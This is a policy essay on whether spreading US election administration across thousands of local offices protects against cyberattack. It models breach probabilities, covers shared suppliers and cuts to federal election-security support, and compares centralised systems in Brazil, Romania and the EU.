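A county can check its own results page against its own poll tapes, but it won't learn that an intruder has altered the pages of 20 other counties unless someone collects the counties' reports. That is difficult when more than 10,000 jurisdictions run American elections. Many officials still regard this dispersal as a defence in itself. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center called it "a form of resilience" when he addressed House Democrats in April (Norden (2026), in *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden*).

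### What dispersion protects

An attacker who breaks into one county's network can normally reach only that county's systems. To alter results across a state, they would have to get into many offices with different equipment, passwords and procedures. Hackers who breached the UK Electoral Commission could reach the details of tens of millions of voters because it kept copies of the local registers in one place.

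Spreading the work across many places also gives many people the chance to notice a false result. In Venezuela in 2024, volunteers used tally tapes from individual polling places to disprove the total announced by the national authority.

Dividing the work also makes an election harder for a government to capture. On 10 July 2026 the White House fired two members of the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). The firings may affect future equipment standards, but they gave nobody control of a county's ballots. Replacing the members of a national commission that ran registration, voting and counting would have mattered far more.

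Insiders can compromise local offices too. The officials who let outsiders copy voting software in Coffee and Mesa counties held ordinary local posts, and among 10,000 offices, a few people will probably always be willing to do the same. Those insiders could affect only their own county's count, but the copied software could spread beyond the county.

### Where it fails

Small offices are the most obvious weakness. Many have one full-time employee or none, and one person can hardly run elections and also watch a network for intruders.

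Local election offices are also not fully independent of one another, because they buy from the same few companies. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated in 2017 that the three largest suppliers of voting equipment served about 92% of eligible voters. The market has changed since then but is still concentrated. Georgia uses one supplier's equipment in all 159 counties, so every county would share any flaw in it.

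State voter registers also connect local offices. In most states, local staff work directly on a single state platform, so if it fails, every county loses access at once. A county with weak security can also endanger the others through its link to the register. When ransomware hit Fulton County in 2024, Georgia cut the county's link as a precaution. This protected the other counties but interrupted election work in one of the state's largest.

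Finally, a single county can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Political scientists later estimated that a confusing ballot layout in Palm Beach County had led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to choose Patrick Buchanan by mistake. No attack was involved, and the other 66 counties could not make up for the error.

### A hundred offices

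To see how much protection dispersion gives, suppose a state has 100 election offices of equal size and an attacker has a 5% chance of breaching each one. Suppose also that breaching one office doesn't change the chance of breaching another.

If an attacker has a 5% chance of breaching each of 100 offices, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it breaches none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. At least one breach is therefore 99.4% likely, and the attacker will breach five offices on average. But the chance of breaching 30 offices chosen in advance is 0.05^30, or about 10^-39, and the chance of breaching any 30 is about one in a million billion.

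Now suppose 60 of the offices buy their electronic pollbooks from the same company, and the attacker has a 5% chance of breaching it. A single breach can reach all 60 offices, so the chance of reaching at least 30 rises from practically zero to about 5%. The attacker might still fail in some offices, such as those where staff test updates before installing them. Even so, the number of separate suppliers is a better guide to the risk of widespread failure than the number of separate offices.

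How much protection comes from dividing the count among local offices also depends on the margin of victory. Suppose each office counts 10,000 votes, and an intruder who breaches an office can also alter its count, which air gaps normally prevent. If Alice beats Bob by 20,000 votes statewide, the intruder has to switch more than 10,000. With five breached offices, that is over 2,000 votes in each, or more than one in five, and local people would probably notice. If Alice wins by 600, the intruder needs to switch just 301 votes, about 3% of one office's count, and is almost certain to breach at least one office. In a race that close, dividing the count gives almost no protection, and the result depends on the hand check of the paper ballots.

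### When small offices become worth attacking

The 5% in the example partly reflects a time when skilled attackers were scarce and a county with 8,000 voters was rarely worth a week of their work. An AI agent that costs perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars to run can attack every county, which raises each office's chance of a breach even if its defences stay the same.

| Chance of breaching each office | Offices breached on average | Chance of breaching at least one | Chance of breaching 30 or more |
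|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99.4% | About 1 in a million billion |
| 10% | 10 | 99.997% | About 1 in 40 million |
| 20% | 20 | Almost certain | About 1% |
| 30% | 30 | Almost certain | 54% |

Doubling the chance from 5% to 10% changes little in practice, but between 10% and 30% the protection against a widespread breach disappears. Nobody knows the true figure for American election offices, so the table can't show how near they are to that range.

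The table also makes dispersion look safer than it is, because it assumes that offices fail independently. An agent that finds a vulnerability in a common email program could use it against every office that runs the program, and those offices would fail together. Dispersion reduces this risk only if the offices use different software, and 10,000 small offices mostly use the same commercial products.

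An attacker who had breached all 100 local networks would still need people in each of the 100 storerooms to tamper with the paper ballots. Poll workers and the observers who watch a count are also hard to compromise all at once. Spreading ballots and people across many places therefore protects an election about as well as it did before AI agents. Spreading election systems across many weakly defended networks protects it much less, and may leave each network worse defended than a single well-run one would be.

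### Which harms dispersion limits

Spreading election administration across many local offices makes it hard to change the outcome of a contest with a wide margin, because an attacker would have to compromise many of them. It gives little protection in a close contest, or in one where most counties share a supplier. In those cases officials need trustworthy paper records and a hand check that can overturn the machine count.

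Running elections locally limits interruptions to voting fairly well. If one county's pollbooks fail, voters in the next county don't notice. But an outage in a state register or a large supplier's service crosses county lines, and an attacker who wants to tilt a race only needs to target counties that favour one party. If breaching any one of five counties would be enough, and each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the attacker has about a 23% chance of succeeding.

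For ballot secrecy, the equipment matters more than the number of election offices. Each of Georgia's 159 counties has its own office, but a Princeton researcher recovered the order of voting in 114 of them because every county used scanners with the same flaw.

Dispersion does least for public trust, and may harm it. Among 10,000 offices, something will go wrong on every Election Day, and people who want to discredit the result can pick the worst case. An attacker with the same goal needs to breach only one office, and the chance of at least one breach is 99.4% in the example. But dispersion also leaves many local witnesses who can say what really happened.

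### What Washington built and then cut

Central help can make up for the weakness of small offices. The federal government began to provide it after the Russian operation of 2016. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) designated election systems as critical infrastructure, which gave states and localities access to federal monitoring, security assessments and help after an attack. Taking part was voluntary. According to the Brennan Center, more than $1 billion in federal grants also helped states update their election technology between 2018 and 2024.

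CISA, created in 2018, carried out most of this work. Norden reports that CISA conducted more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election offices in 2023 and 2024. Even if every cybersecurity assessment went to a different office, they would have reached only about 7% of jurisdictions in two years. Most small offices relied on lighter services, such as automatic scanning and alerts.

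CISA also paid for the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a national network through which officials and suppliers exchanged warnings. Its monitoring protected individual offices and revealed national patterns that no single county could see. For example, a scan of one county's website means little, but the same scan against 300 counties in a night suggests a campaign.

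In March 2025 the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of which served election officials. DHS stopped funding EI-ISAC. According to OPB, CISA also put on leave more than a dozen people who had worked on elections. In September 2025 CISA told California that it would no longer join a task force that supported the state's county election offices.

The administration gave several reasons. Kristi Noem, who became Homeland Security secretary, said at her confirmation hearing in January 2025 that CISA had strayed from its mission by working on misinformation. Many Republicans believed this work had led social media companies to suppress lawful speech. CISA later said that ending the funding would remove duplicated work and let it focus on its most important tasks. Noem told the state officials' association that services would remain available, and a CISA spokeswoman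 said in November 2025 that its experts were ready to advise on elections if asked. Los Angeles County told reporters that CISA still supplied threat intelligence, network monitoring and equipment testing, though local offices now had to pay for some services.

The complaint about misinformation is worth taking seriously. An agency that takes part in disputes over what people may say about elections will have trouble being accepted as a neutral source of technical help, and EI-ISAC had passed officials' reports of false posts to social media companies. But the cuts went well beyond that activity. Searching a county's network for intruders does not involve speech, and a different organisation could have done it if the administration distrusted the existing one.

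### Firings, a warning letter and distrust

In July 2026, the White House fired two Democratic members of the EAC, Ben Hovland and Thomas Hicks. A third member, the Republican Christy McCormick, reportedly resigned (Johnson, 2026, *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates*). Congress required the commission to be bipartisan, but the Supreme Court had recently given presidents broad power to fire executive branch officials at will. Hovland said the firings would make people less confident that the commission was working in a bipartisan way.

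The commission has four seats, and by law its official decisions need three votes, so after those departures it could not adopt a new equipment standard until new members took office. Its staff kept testing equipment and in August approved the final test report on VotingWorks' new system.

In the same week the Department of Justice warned all 50 states in a letter that it would prosecute any election official who "knowingly retains non-citizens" on a voter register or helps them to vote. Noncitizens may not vote in federal elections, and officials have a legal duty to keep their registers accurate, so the department was threatening to enforce existing law. The word "knowingly" should protect an official who makes an honest mistake. Many officials still felt intimidated. They had watched the president repeat claims of widespread noncitizen voting that Norden and others call false, and feared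 that prosecutors might treat a disagreement over records as a crime.

Several secretaries of state told Johnson that the greatest threat to their elections was the federal government, ahead of foreign countries and AI. The two the article names, Tobias Read of Oregon and Adrian Fontes of Arizona, are Democrats, and Fontes was running for re-election. Republican officials may not share their view. Concern about losing CISA's services was bipartisan, however, since the association that wrote to Noem represents secretaries of state from both parties.

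Distrust between state and federal officials can delay warnings to other states. After hackers altered Arizona's candidate portal in June 2025, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes delayed telling CISA because his office had "lost confidence" in the agency's good faith. His office could investigate with state help, but other states with similar portals may have lost time to check their own. Such a delay would most help an attacker with AI agents, because an agent can move on to the next state within minutes.

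### What states are building instead

According to Norden, 75% of local officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey reported no additional resources to make up for the federal cuts, and only 6% said the state and local response had fully closed the gap. These are officials' own judgements, and an office may receive help from a state agency without counting it as a new resource. Still, the figures make it unlikely that states have replaced the federal programme.

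Election officials are arranging help without waiting for the federal government. In the survey, 89% planned to work with at least one other state or local agency on the 2026 election, and 54% planned to work with an information technology agency. Montana, New Jersey and Pennsylvania have working groups that match election offices with help from across the state government. Georgia's emergency management agency scans and assesses election offices' systems. Former CISA election specialists helped launch the Election Security Exchange, which publishes threat analysis and advice.

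States have also joined multistate networks. EI-ISAC's parent organisation relies on membership fees, and by April 2026 at least 13 states had bought memberships covering all their government offices. At least ten states belong to a joint operations centre, started by North Dakota, where their security staff share intelligence directly. In July, Fontes described Arizona's arrangement as a "loose and often informal network" that was nowhere near as robust as a federal one.

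These networks have gaps. Thirteen states pay membership fees. If no one else could share warnings, two states picked at random would have about a 6% chance of being able to warn each other. The true figure is higher because some other states, local offices and suppliers have access through different arrangements. A county in a state without any membership can sign up for free advice, but nobody monitors its network.

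In an Associated Press story carried by OPB, Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, said that states might find other providers for services such as security testing but have no other source for classified intelligence briefings. In October, as the midterms approached, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening.

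### More centralised countries

Brazil has centralised its election technology more than any other large democracy. Its Superior Electoral Court develops the software for voting machines that more than 150 million registered voters use, and results usually come out the same evening. A single expert team can protect the system and install a fix everywhere, which no American state can do for its neighbours. Whelan recommends Brazil's steady attention to election technology as a model. However, the machines give voters no paper ballot. Outsiders can check the addition using a tape printed at each polling place, but nobody can recount the votes if the shared software recorded them wrongly.

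European Union countries mostly use computers for voter registers and collecting results. Twenty-one of the 27 member states add up results electronically, according to *Mapping and remedying vulnerabilities in the EU's critical infrastructure* (Passamera, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Only Estonia allowed online voting in the 2024 European elections.

Romania runs its election software centrally and counts paper ballots locally. The software includes a web-based national register, a system that tracks turnout and blocks people from voting twice, and a program that checks polling places' result sheets for inconsistencies before they go into the national total. Polling-station staff count the ballots on video. In 2024 attackers compromised a server linked to the electoral authority's network, but a recount of the paper ballots confirmed the first-round totals. This arrangement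 seems better than Brazil's or the typical American one, because small offices don't have to defend the national systems and an intruder in those systems can't alter the paper ballots. However, the central register is a single target, and an outage on election day could affect the whole country.

### The European Parliament's proposal

The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires organisations that provide essential services to assess their risks, take protective measures and report serious disruptions to national authorities. Neither the directive nor NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, lists election infrastructure as a sector. Both cover parts of public administration, so some national electoral authorities may fall under them, depending on how each country applies the rules.

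A parliamentary committee asked for elections to go on the list in 2023. In June 2026 the special committee on the European Democracy Shield, a wider plan against foreign interference, repeated the request in a report calling for electoral infrastructure to become critical infrastructure, including through a revision of the directive. The committee adopted the report by 20 votes to nine, with two abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs step up fight against foreign meddling with EU resilience centre plan*. The full Parliament adopted it on 15 September by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026).

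The vote doesn't change any law. The European Commission would have to propose a revision, and member states would have to agree to it. The Commission proposed amendments to NIS2 in January 2026 but did not add elections.

Austria's Freedom Party (FPÖ), a right-wing opponent of EU integration, voted against the report. In the party's *Democracy Shield wird zum Zensurschild* (2026), MEP Petra Steger argued that the Shield uses disinformation as a pretext for monitoring and influencing political debate. Her objection concerns online speech, which takes up much of the report, and would not apply to a law that only required electoral authorities to protect their computers. American conservatives made much the same complaint about CISA. Governments that want lasting support for election security would probably do better to keep it separate from any programme that judges what people say online.

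If elections joined the list, the Commission could offer electoral authorities cross-border training and exercises, and member states would share information about them through an existing group. Passamera adds that a proposed rule barring high-risk foreign suppliers from public contracts would apply to election equipment if NIS2 covered it. The rule would help against suppliers controlled by a hostile government, but not against an attacker who breaks into a trustworthy supplier that many offices depend on. Reducing the number of permitted suppliers could make that second problem worse.

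The legal duties could also fail to cover the weakest offices. NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations, and the directive on critical entities covers public administration only at central government level. A town hall that runs its own polling stations would gain little from these duties unless the national authority had to help it.

The European Centre for Democratic Resilience has pooled warnings and expertise from member states since February 2026. The Parliament also wants a legal act that would make the centre structurally autonomous, according to EPD's *The European Parliament’s Democracy Shield Report*, a summary by a European network of democracy organisations. American experience partly supports this request. DHS could end EI-ISAC's funding with a letter because no law required the funding. But a law created the EAC, and that did not protect its members from dismissal.

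### What to keep local, share and diversify

Local offices should keep the paper records and the staff who work with them. They should store and count ballots in many places, post poll tapes where voters cast their ballots, and have printed pollbooks that staff can use when the state's systems are down. Each office should also be able to switch to paper without waiting for a central body's approval, because a county that has lost its network may be unable to ask for it. In states where local staff work directly on a central register, each county should regularly receive its own offline copy.

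Small offices should share almost all the work of defending networks. Since 2018 Illinois has sent specialists called cyber navigators to help its county election offices, so counties don't need to hire their own. In the invented state with 100 offices, five specialists could each look after 20. States should also provide secure email, round-the-clock monitoring, replacement networks and help after a break-in. The federal government is still best placed to supply foreign intelligence and to notice when the same attack appears in many states.

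A shared service becomes a target because breaching it can expose every office that uses it. Suppose all 100 offices join a monitoring service that cuts each one's chance of a breach from 5% to 1%, but the service itself has a 1% chance of a breach that exposes everyone. The average number of breached offices falls from five to about two, while the chance of at least 30 being breached rises from practically zero to about 1%. Most states should accept that risk, since most offices are poorly defended now, but they can reduce it. A monitoring service can receive copies of an office's network records without being able to change anything, and it should have no connection to the equipment that counts votes.

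Using different systems matters most where no paper record can correct a fault, so it is less important for ballot scanners than for electronic pollbooks, registers and ballot-on-demand printers. A state that uses one company's scanners everywhere can still find and correct a wrong count if voters mark ballots by hand and officials audit them properly, and a single system simplifies training and updates. If pollbooks, registers or printers fail, a hand count can't recover the votes of people who left the queue without voting.

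For systems such as electronic pollbooks, each polling place gains more from a fallback that doesn't share a supplier with the main system than from the state buying from several companies. If half the counties use one company's pollbooks and half use another's, an attacker who wants to disrupt a close race can choose whichever product is weaker. A printed voter list is the cheapest fallback. Contracts should also require suppliers to tell every customer promptly when somebody breaks into their network, since counties that depend on the same company have no other quick way to find out that they share a problem.
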